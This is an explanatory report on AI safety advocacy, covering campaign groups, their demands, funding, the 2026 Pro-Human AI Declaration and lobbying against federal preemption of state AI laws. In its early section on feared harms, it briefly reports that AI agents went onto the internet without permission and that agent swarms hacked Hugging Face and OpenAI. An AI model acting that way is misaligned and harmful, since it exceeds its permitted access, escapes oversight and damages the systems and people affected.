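# Coalitions and Media Strategy in AI Safety Campaigns

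## Who campaigns on AI risk and what they ask for

AI safety advocacy is organised public or political work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of the organisations involved were founded in 2023 or later. They agree on some issues and disagree on others with AI ethics groups, which work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some people in AI ethics think talk of extinction distracts from those harms, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions.

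### The harms they fear

The gravest fear is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writing for the campaign group ControlAI, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that people would be building something very powerful that they do not understand and cannot predict or control, and that it could kill everyone.

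Other fears do not depend on superintelligence. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump warned in a letter, first published by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), of systems that can help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a joint text by unions, faith groups and others that Sharing4Good reproduces, objects to machines taking over most jobs and the roles of carer and companion. Loss of control became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gone on to the internet without permission. In OpenAI's case, Texas Public Radio reports, swarms of agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself.

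Campaigners differ over how many of these harms to talk about. ControlAI talks only about extinction, and its leaders count staff time spent on job loss or autonomous weapons as a failure. Humans in Control, a volunteer organisation, starts with jobs, scams and child safety, then moves on to systems that nobody can control.

### Why they turned to the public

For years, people worried about AI risk worked mainly with researchers and officials. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the oldest groups, began in 2014 and soon set up an academic grant programme in AI safety with seed money from Elon Musk, according to its *Finances* page.

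ControlAI's leaders explain the change of audience by how governments act. Only the executive branch can negotiate a treaty on AI, they argue, and it seldom takes a bold position unprompted. Ministers and officials follow cues from colleagues, legislators, the news and voters. If those cues all come from one small faction, officials dismiss it, so the concern has to reach them from many sides. Miotti and colleagues add that in more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, they usually found that nobody had explained extinction risk to the lawmaker before. They blame experts who voice the fear at private parties but soften it in public.

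Humans in Control's organisers see a lack of political will as the main obstacle to an international agreement, though they grant that one would also take policy development and diplomacy. They want volunteers to question candidates in the 2028 presidential primaries, while the candidates are still forming their views.

It is hard to say how far public pressure has moved governments. ControlAI reports that more than 110 UK lawmakers, about half of those it briefed, later supported its campaign, though politicians risk little by signing a statement. The White House began to consider oversight of frontier models in spring 2026, but The New York Times attributed the change to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Protests are still small. One outside Anthropic's San Francisco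 office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base.

### The organisations

Four groups combine research or policy expertise with lobbying:

- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does technical and policy research and has a separate lobbying arm.
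- The Future of Life Institute makes grants, develops policy positions and pays for public outreach.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which a former congressman, Brad Carson, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, advises and lobbies US policymakers, as its page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* sets out.
- Encode AI works on state laws in California and New York and opposes attempts in Washington to override them.

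Two rely on members and volunteers:

- PauseAI organises protests and local groups in many countries; PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* page gives its legal home as a Dutch foundation, and PauseAI US is a separate body.
- Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, trains volunteers to recruit and lead teams of their own, mainly in states that vote early in the primaries.

The last two specialise by audience:

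- ControlAI briefs legislators in the UK, the US and Canada and helps citizens write to them.
- Humans First organises conservatives and Trump supporters.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traced Humans First to CAIS, whose managing director and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026. It opened to the public in March with a left wing and a right wing under one nonpartisan name. A month later it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the joint body could not function because left and right have different vocabularies and ways of working. According to Transformer, the group also changed because critics the president listens to had been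 attacking its ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety work.

### From disclosure to a ban

The mildest demand is for disclosure laws, which let a company build and release what it likes as long as it publishes how it handles severe risks. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a central figure behind one such law, California's SB 53, the Frontier AI Transparency Act. Encode defends such laws against federal preemption, in which a US federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

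The Humans First letter of May 2026 called for mandatory testing and government approval before release. By then, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had voluntary arrangements with a US government testing centre. Approval is much harder to win than mandatory testing, because a failed test would then stop a product. Axios reports that even administration officials who favour testing have backed away from requiring approval.

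Binding standards would put legal duties on AI developers. ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025 would impose duties through liability instead, by classifying AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems cause.

An internationally agreed slowdown goes further, and part of the industry has moved towards supporting one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) noted that by mid-June 2026 Anthropic had proposed that AI companies slow down collectively. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions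 across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who agreed. Trump refused a slowdown. PauseAI wants a pause enforced by a binding treaty. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, also wants slower development but would cut China off from US AI technology altogether, which seems hard to reconcile with any agreement China would have to join.

The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a prohibition, a new cabinet-level agency to enforce it, and a pause on advanced development until a regulator has rules and model reviews in place. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition, which goes much further than the statement it offers British lawmakers. Humans in Control would bar any company or country from developing superintelligence "unless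 there is strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled".

The argument for going straight to a ban on superintelligence is that experts disagree about every plan for building it safely, but all can accept that it won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. ControlAI's leaders concede that a ban would slow general-purpose AI considerably and that countries would give up economic and military advantages.

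### Earned and paid media

Campaigns reach the public through earned and paid media. Earned media is news coverage and interviews that a campaign does not pay for; a journalist decides whether to run the story and how to frame it. Paid media is advertising and sponsored content, where the campaign chooses the words and audiences know that someone paid for the space. ControlAI says its outreach to journalists led to 22 publications, including pieces in TIME and The Guardian, and it also buys advertising. It paid for some of its 14 collaborations with creators (people or studios with their own online audiences) and got others free. Miotti and colleagues observe that a striking public statement brings a burst of earned coverage that soon fades unless a sustained campaign follows.

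### What US law lets each group say

A group's tax status determines what it may say in an election year. The labels for these groups come from the US tax code, except for "super PAC", which means a type of political committee regulated by the Federal Election Commission.

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urging a vote for or against a candidate | No | Yes, if this is not its main activity | Yes, with unlimited spending but no coordination with candidates |
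| Lobbying for or against laws | Yes, within limits | Yes, without limit | Rarely its business |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Public disclosure of donors | Mostly optional | Mostly optional | Compulsory |
| Example | Future of Life Institute | ARI, ControlAI | Leading the Future |

One example is the 2026 congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. A charity could explain the act to voters but could not tell them to support Bores. Super PACs had no such restriction, and WYSU (2026) reported that by June groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent more than $15 million on messages for and against him.

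Many organisations therefore pair a (c)(3) with a (c)(4). Humans in Control uses its (c)(3) for public education, volunteer training and local chapters, and its (c)(4) for the candidate work that the charity cannot legally fund. It tells donors that (c)(4) money is especially useful at present. Such money is harder to raise because donors get no tax relief. CAIS also has a (c)(4) arm and a now inactive political action committee. Legal forms differ outside the US. ControlAI's *About Us* page describes its British body as a private company limited by guarantee, and PauseAI's foundation has Dutch charity status.

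### Where the money comes from

A few wealthy people supply much of the money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. FLI says it has received more than 1,800 donations over the years and keeps trying to broaden its base, but its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor supplied 99% of that year's revenue. The Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit with FLI's executive director on its board, gave $45.2 million, which matches that share. FLI names the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin as its biggest donor by far, because of a very large gift in 2021, and says he has no role in its decisions.

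The other major funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who backs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for ARI. By early 2024 it had given CAIS more than $10.5 million, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $9.2 million from Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures in 2023, much of which is probably included in the $10.5 million, and $333,333 from OpenAI's non-profit in 2024.

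Most of the groups have rules about taking money from the industry they want to restrain. FLI refuses donations from any AI company. ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the US. Encode, according to its *Donate* page, refuses donations from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier companies but accepts them from those companies' rank-and-file staff. Humans in Control has nearly the same policy. ARI still has an indirect tie to the industry, because some of the money behind it comes from Moskovitz, an investor in the frontier company Anthropic.

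Opponents point to concentrated funding when they call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a rich donor's project presented as a grassroots movement. CAIS did start the group with a loan. Kremer had not repaid it by the summer of 2026 and would not disclose its size, but denies taking any money from Moskovitz. The charge fits the group's origins better than the people who turn up to protest. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 protesters in New Jersey who had come to stop a local data centre and mostly knew Humans First only by name. Irreplaceable, a student campaign that launched in August 2026, faces the same accusation. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, an openly hostile account, reports that the campaign pays organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors.

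Whether the field has too little money depends on which part of it one looks at. ControlAI cannot yet process small gifts and asks individuals for $100,000 or more. It wants $50 million a year, and its leaders put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with that budget and 30% with $500 million, though they admit these figures are mostly gut feeling. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups badly underfunded, but has an interest in saying so, having founded one. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees of AI companies to grow rich as their firms go public and to give heavily. Leicht worries that only a handful of like-minded organisations can absorb the money, and that such visible giving to so few groups would provoke a backlash.

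### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- March and May 2023: open letters call for a pause and name extinction as a risk.
- Autumn 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI and Britain hosts a safety summit, as Columbia Journalism Review reports.
- July 2025: Congress almost unanimously defeats a moratorium on state AI laws; Trump later issues an order against such laws, writes Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach*.
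- August 2025: industry figures commit over $100 million to a political network, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.
- June 2026: the US government restricts Anthropic's Fable model.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns; Sanders introduces the superintelligence ban.
- By mid-October 2026: six AI companies have signed a White House accord; safety-minded super PACs have become a major funding force, report Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.
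- November 2026: the midterms favour candidates who back AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety.
- December 2026: Sanders's bill has not become law.

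## How a left-right coalition was assembled in New Orleans

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of principles that trade unions, evangelical leaders, progressive Democrats and Steve Bannon had all endorsed. NBC News reported in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* that more than 40 organisations backed it at its release. The fullest account of how FLI brought the signatories together is The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). Nguyen wrote that the range of signatories was the broadest the reporter had seen on any political document.

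### Invitations and secrecy

FLI first tested the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, then personally invited people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme War Room, attended both meetings. About 90 people came to New Orleans, and none knew who else FLI had invited until they walked into the room.

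Tegmark had spent months recruiting some members of the coalition. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), told Nguyen that her union had talked with him at length and found that FLI's outlook closely matched its own rules for AI in schools. She could not attend but helped draft the text and signed it.

The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Secrecy probably helped this coalition more than it would an ordinary conference. Guests who do not know who else is coming cannot refuse because of another guest, and if nobody can quote them, they can agree with an opponent without having to explain themselves to their own side. Secrecy also means that almost everything known about the discussion comes from the organisers and from participants who liked the result.

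The meeting almost certainly took place from 26 to 28 January 2026, the dates given on its agenda page and in the version of the Declaration that FLI issued at the time. Nguyen puts it in early January.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, opened the meeting by asking for actionable progress and a declaration by the end, according to *Keep the Future Human*. Richardson, who wrote the account, is communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which signed the Declaration. Participants discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Those questions match three of the Declaration's five headings, so FLI had probably settled much of the framework in advance. The conversation ranged from "digital feudalism", in which a few platforms own the online spaces everyone else depends on, to despair among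 young men.

Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed. He recalled three points in particular: AI alone should not control lethal weapons, companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and AI should not become a legal person. The Declaration includes the last two. It has no separate principle on the first, but it bars AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction.

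### The contrast with Asilomar

FLI had produced a set of principles before, with very different guests. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, drew more than 100 prominent people from technology and led to 23 principles for AI research. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *The Asilomar AI Principles* quotes a description of them as among the earliest and most influential of their kind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and representatives of Google, Intel and Apple signed the principles.

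This time FLI kept the industry out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen companies' interests dominate other events because of their size and money. Aguirre's reason was more political. People he had once worked alongside now ran corporations that were racing each other to build artificial general intelligence and had to satisfy shareholders, and the US government, the one institution that could have restrained them, was backing them.

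The exclusion was aimed at the big developers and had small exceptions. The agenda page lists the head of a firm called Servitium AI and Connor Leahy, who is chief executive of the AI start-up Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI.

By leaving the companies out, FLI gave up any chance of getting promises from the people who build frontier models. If Aguirre is right about what happened after Asilomar, that was a small loss, since the 2017 signatures did not prevent the race. But without the companies, the Declaration can work only through governments, courts or customers, so it depends much more on who the other signatories are and whom they can influence.

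### What each partner brought and wanted

Nguyen wrote that the guest list remained private, but the public agenda page lists at least 100 people, most with their employers and many with short biographies. Twelve worked for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, which helped run the event. That leaves at least 82 guests, close to the reported 90, though some of those listed may not have attended.

The table sorts the main groups. The last two columns draw on the biographies, on Richardson's account and on what participants told reporters.

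| Type of partner | Examples on the agenda page | What they bring | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Organised members whom lawmakers notice | Guardrails in workplaces and schools, a share of the gains |
| Faith groups | Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, Sinai and Synapses, AI and Faith | Trusted local networks, moral authority | Protection of human dignity, help with worries about youth and jobs |
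| Parents | Parents RISE!, Parents SOS, ParentsTogether | Testimony from bereaved families, a large audience | Safe product design, companies that answer for harm to children |
| Civil liberties and democracy groups | ACLU, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Common Cause | Legal and policy expertise | Privacy, fair treatment by systems already in use |
| Conservative institutions | Heritage Foundation, American Affairs, War Room | A hearing among Republicans and Trump supporters | Defence of family, children and the human person |
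| Progressive campaigns | Progressive Democrats of America, Demand Progress, Ekō | Mass mailing lists, campaign experience | Curbs on corporate power and concentrated wealth |
| AI safety groups | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI US, Encode | The technical case, full-time staff | No superintelligence unless people can control it |

Weingarten argued that the AFT on its own would have had limited effect in pressing lawmakers on child safety. She said lawmakers would become nervous if it arrived with other unions, religious organisations and allies from the opposing party.

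Unions nevertheless had little presence at the meeting. The agenda page lists only one person from a union body, Sunny Glottmann of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. FLI at first named the federation itself as a signatory, and The Verge had to print a correction. The AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did sign, which gives labour more weight in the published text than it seems to have had at the meeting.

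Religious guests were more numerous, with at least seven on the list, including a rabbi, an assistant pastor and the Latter-day Saints' head of AI governance. Richardson reports that participants saw religious communities as essential partners because people trust them, but that many of those communities felt unprepared to deal with AI. FLI can offer them help with this in return. It employs a theologian, Brian Boyd, to explain AI to congregations and connect them with one another, and another staff member, Will Jones, to lead its religious engagement. It also has a labour organiser, Wes McEnany. FLI therefore had paid staff working continuously to recruit these partners, in addition to the New Orleans meeting.

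The parents came partly from an older campaign for online safety, as did the youth groups. Joann Bogard's 15-year-old son died in 2019 after copying a "choking challenge" that spread on social media, and she now campaigns for laws on how companies design AI products. Design It For Us, which young people started in 2023 to make online products safer, says it has helped to pass five state laws. Few AI safety groups can claim a similar record, and FLI gained from the campaigners' experience without first having to persuade anyone about superintelligence.

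Attendance did not always lead to endorsement. Heritage had two people on the agenda page, and the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had one each, but none of the three endorsed the final Declaration. The Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation are also missing from the list of endorsing organisations, although some of their staff signed as individuals. The list has since grown to about 300 organisations, but it includes duplicates and small travel and photography businesses, so the total is a poor measure of political strength. The first few dozen names matter more because the unions, churches and advocacy groups are concentrated there.

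FLI could build on its October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the businessman Richard Branson had already signed. The Declaration added mostly institutions.

### From draft to vote

FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes a text that people wrote over several in-person workshops and that the New Orleans gathering then ratified. Weingarten's role fits that description, since she worked on the draft without attending. Two dated versions show how little changed after New Orleans. FLI's January text and the one it published in March agree word for word on the three subjects where hard bargaining seemed most likely:

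- **Superintelligence:** Both versions would prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.
- **Personhood:** Both rule out legal personhood for AI systems, and both also oppose designing systems that would deserve it.
- **Liability:** Both would hold developers and deployers legally liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls, with time limits for lawsuits that allow for harm that emerges slowly. Both want criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

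The match shows that the organisations FLI signed up in the five weeks after the January text did not get these clauses softened. The guests may still have had influence, because that text may already contain their edits.

The January text had signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, which left them room to reject individual details. The March text dropped that sentence, so endorsers appear to accept the whole text. Project Liberty Institute, which studies how to give people more control over technology and their data, qualified its own endorsement. It supports the Declaration's "animating vision" but adds that some provisions on liability and competition need more work before they can become policy.

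Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the Declaration. That is remarkable for a room that included supporters of both Bannon and Sanders, but Tegmark had chosen the guests, the companies most likely to object were absent, and principles with little content are easy to approve. The vote shows that people with opposed politics can agree on this wording, but it is not evidence of how they would vote on a bill.

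Reports also differ on the number of principles. FLI counts 33, while an AFP report, carried by TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* and by Dawn, gives 34. The draft on the agenda page lists "Capability Honesty" under two different headings, which makes 34 entries but only 33 distinct principles. The final text lists it once, so 33 is correct, and AFP probably worked from a copy with the duplicate.

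### Principles or demands

Some of the 33 principles come much closer than others to being demands, meaning instructions to a particular government or company. A legislator could turn some of them into a bill fairly quickly, such as those requiring companies to label AI content that people could mistake for human work and to test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts. The criminal penalties for executives are also concrete, though harder to pass.

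Others require very little. "Shared Prosperity" states that AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, but does not mention taxes, wages or ownership, on which a socialist and a Heritage researcher would disagree. "Trustworthiness" and "Genuine Value Creation" are no more specific.

The superintelligence clause, which matters most to AI safety groups, falls somewhere in between. It makes a strong demand, a prohibition, but the Declaration does not define superintelligence or specify who would certify a scientific consensus, how to measure public buy-in, or which authority would enforce the ban. Lawmakers would have to settle these questions without an agreed position from the coalition.

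The broad wording did have a drawback, but the organisers say the Declaration was only ever a beginning. Weingarten said that if government will not act, people have to force it to, and "you start with a statement of principles". Javorsky cited an FLI poll in which every principle had clear majority support as evidence that the agreement extended beyond the guests. Tegmark told AFP that such a broad coalition had never before endorsed a clear alternative to the companies' plans. Allen expected less of the document. He told the meeting that nobody can engineer a pro-human movement, though a founding text might inspire one.

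This is a reasonable defence of writing principles first, but it is less convincing as a prediction that the signatories would then move on to demands together. Two events that spring suggest they would not.

The conservative partners soon had a group of their own. Later in March, Heritage, the Institute for Family Studies and seven other organisations formed the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, according to Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026). The Alliance wants child-safety laws in Congress and the states, and protection for existing state laws, which is a much narrower demand than the Declaration. The Institute for Family Studies belongs to both efforts, while Heritage joined the Alliance but never endorsed the Declaration.

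The other is the quick collapse of Humans First as a cross-party group, which showed that running an organisation together was harder than signing the same agenda. Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, a Center for AI Safety strategist who became known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, both signed the New Orleans agenda page. In March, the Washington Examiner reports, they appeared together before dozens of people at a Humans First meeting in a New York church hall.

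### The petition, the assembly and a second coalition

The Declaration's organisers also needed public support, and Ekō took on the job of gathering it. Ekō is an online campaigning group that claims 23 million members worldwide, and its director, Emma Ruby-Sachs, was on the New Orleans list. One version of its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, had a target of one million signatures, to be delivered to policymakers and company executives around the world. The petition asks people to support the five headings without having to read all the principles under them.

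Ekō also rewrote the message for its own supporters. FLI's preamble refers to family, faith and self-governance, while Ekō uses its petition page to attack Musk and Altman by name and complain of billionaires, spying, "slop" and higher energy and healthcare bills. This is a sensible way to use a coalition, because each partner can address its own supporters in their terms while the shared text stays the same. The risk is that the signatures reflect anger at billionaires as much as support for the Declaration's less familiar clauses, such as those on superintelligence.

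FLI held its next large gathering in public, an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026 to press Congress to act faster. Both Sanders and Bannon were on the programme. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) also lists religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Despite that headline, Sanders's spokesperson said the two men were not coordinating and did not want to appear together, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026). FLI could include both because neither had to deal with the other directly.

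Congress was largely unpersuaded, at least that week. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported some guardrails, but that companies should police safety themselves and a moratorium would let China win. The House did schedule a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. The bill addressed one source of voters' anger about AI, but none of the Declaration's main principles. When the Declaration came out in March, Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America had said he could foresee no political opposition to it from left or right. By September, Johnson was rejecting a moratorium outright, and President Trump was calling the industry's own warnings exaggerated.

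Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, on the day of the assembly. The coalition shares people and a slogan with the Declaration but has its own staff and programme. Its five co-founders are Aguirre; Frank McCourt, the businessman who founded Project Liberty; Max Henderson of the organisation Ergo Impact; and the coalition's two executives, Tomicah Tillemann and Lara Galinsky. Tillemann had endorsed the Declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute, and Galinsky was on the New Orleans list as Project Liberty's head of partnerships. FLI and Project Liberty sit on the steering committee with Ergo Impact, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

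The coalition divides its work into five streams:

- **Policy:** aligning work on state, federal and international rules.
- **Technology:** designing a "pro-human AI stack", meaning an architecture for AI systems that are safe, open and fair.
- **Middle powers:** helping countries other than the US and China to coordinate their strategies.
- **Messaging:** developing campaigns on messages that move people from concern to action.
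- **Markets:** creating demand and incentives for better AI products.

This answers part of the complaint about New Orleans, because there are now people whose job is to turn principles into policy. It also changes the character of the alliance. Project Liberty describes the members as organisations in technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building, and does not mention unions or churches. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and an AI governance programme at Oxford. Groups like these can write policy and build software, but they do not have the congregations and union locals that Weingarten was counting on to make lawmakers nervous. Although FLI helped found the coalition, none of its five workstreams mentions a prohibition on superintelligence.

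## Joint letters and lobbying on particular laws

The Pro-Human Declaration asked people to endorse 33 principles and left lawmakers to work out what followed from them. A joint letter addresses only a single decision, often a vote that is days away. One or a few organisations write a short text to named decision-makers, and others sign it. In the United States, campaigners have used joint letters most persistently against federal preemption.

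### How a joint letter works

One organisation, the convener, normally drafts the text and collects the names. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group also on the New Orleans guest list, has led the opposition to three attempts at preemption. Its letters drew about 140 signatories in May 2025, more than 250 in November 2025 and more than 130 in June 2026. It reuses some of the text. The first letter, published as the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), has a passage on harms ranging from rent decisions to biological weapons. The second letter, quoted in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), repeats that passage word for word.

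Other groups then sign, usually through an online form and without a chance to change the text. The number of signatories on a letter like this is only a rough indication of support. The list under Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) includes about a dozen bare web addresses, an entry that reads only "Venice", and both chambers of the Minnesota legislature. Neither chamber is likely to have voted to join, so individual members or staff probably entered their employer's name.

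A narrow demand attracts more signatories because each group can support it for its own reason. School superintendents, nurses, musicians, Greenpeace and the Innocence Project all signed a joint letter to Congress in May 2025, which said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the same bill. Musicians wanted to keep state laws against voice cloning, and civil rights groups wanted to keep rules on biased hiring software. They didn't have to agree on what a good federal law would look like. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said of the coalition in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

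The group that organizes a joint letter has two audiences, legislators and reporters. Demand Progress addressed the June 2026 letter to the four party leaders in Congress and the senior members of every committee with a say over the bill, and added footnotes that their staff could check. Its press release the same day, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), put the number of signatories in the headline and the best-known names near the top, and included a quotation for reporters to copy. Reporters are more likely to cover a letter if they get it first. Humans First, the conservative group, gave Axios the text of its May 2026 letter to President Trump before anyone else had it.

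Letters are easy to ignore because they take so little effort to sign. A legislator can't tell from a signature whether the organisation will phone its members, spend money or do nothing more. Industry letters fail too. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, wrote to Connecticut's governor asking for a veto of a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

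A letter from a single sender can have more influence than a joint letter if the sender has power over the recipient. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

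### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had first proposed the idea a year earlier. Supporters argued that American companies could not compete with China while following fifty different sets of rules.

The committee approved the provision on 14 May, the coalition sent its letter on 19 May, and the House passed the bill on 22 May. There is no sign that the letter changed anything in the House, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that opposition only really picked up after that vote.

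The moratorium fared differently in the Senate, partly because of a mistake by its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. Senate rules keep non-budget matters out of this type of bill, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband and AI. Campaigners quickly warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million set aside for AI, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). This gave senators with no interest in AI a reason to worry about the moratorium.

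State politicians also organised. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed one letter and 40 attorneys general signed another. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a letter from 17 Republican governors. Republican senators could dismiss Greenpeace and the teachers' union more easily than most of their own party's governors. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote, including Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son.

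The industry was also divided. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in The New York Times, reportedly annoying the White House.

On Sunday 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most outspoken Republican opponent, agreed a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night the legal research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the wording might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday advocacy groups passed the analysis on to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly telephoned Blackburn's office, according to Transformer's *Who really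 won the moratorium fight?*. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) criticised the same clause that day. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it after four in the morning on 1 July.

Several groups can claim this victory. *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, an analysis from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, concludes that a letter from 130 organisations about the "undue burden" clause appears to have sparked Blackburn's reversal. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives most of the credit to conservatives. It reports that Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay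 neutral. An associate of Bannon's credited Bannon's programme with changing Blackburn's mind. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, found that fear of catastrophe had little to do with the opposition that killed the provision.

These accounts fit together fairly well. LawAI found the flaw, the organisations showed how many people would complain about it, and Bannon and Davis could hurt a Republican senator's standing with Republican voters. Blackburn said the text did too little for "kids, creators and conservatives", which matches the coalition's complaint but also her long-held priorities. It is impossible to say whether she would have withdrawn without the letter. The coalition can reasonably claim that it was ready to explain a technical clause within a day, while one senator could still be persuaded.

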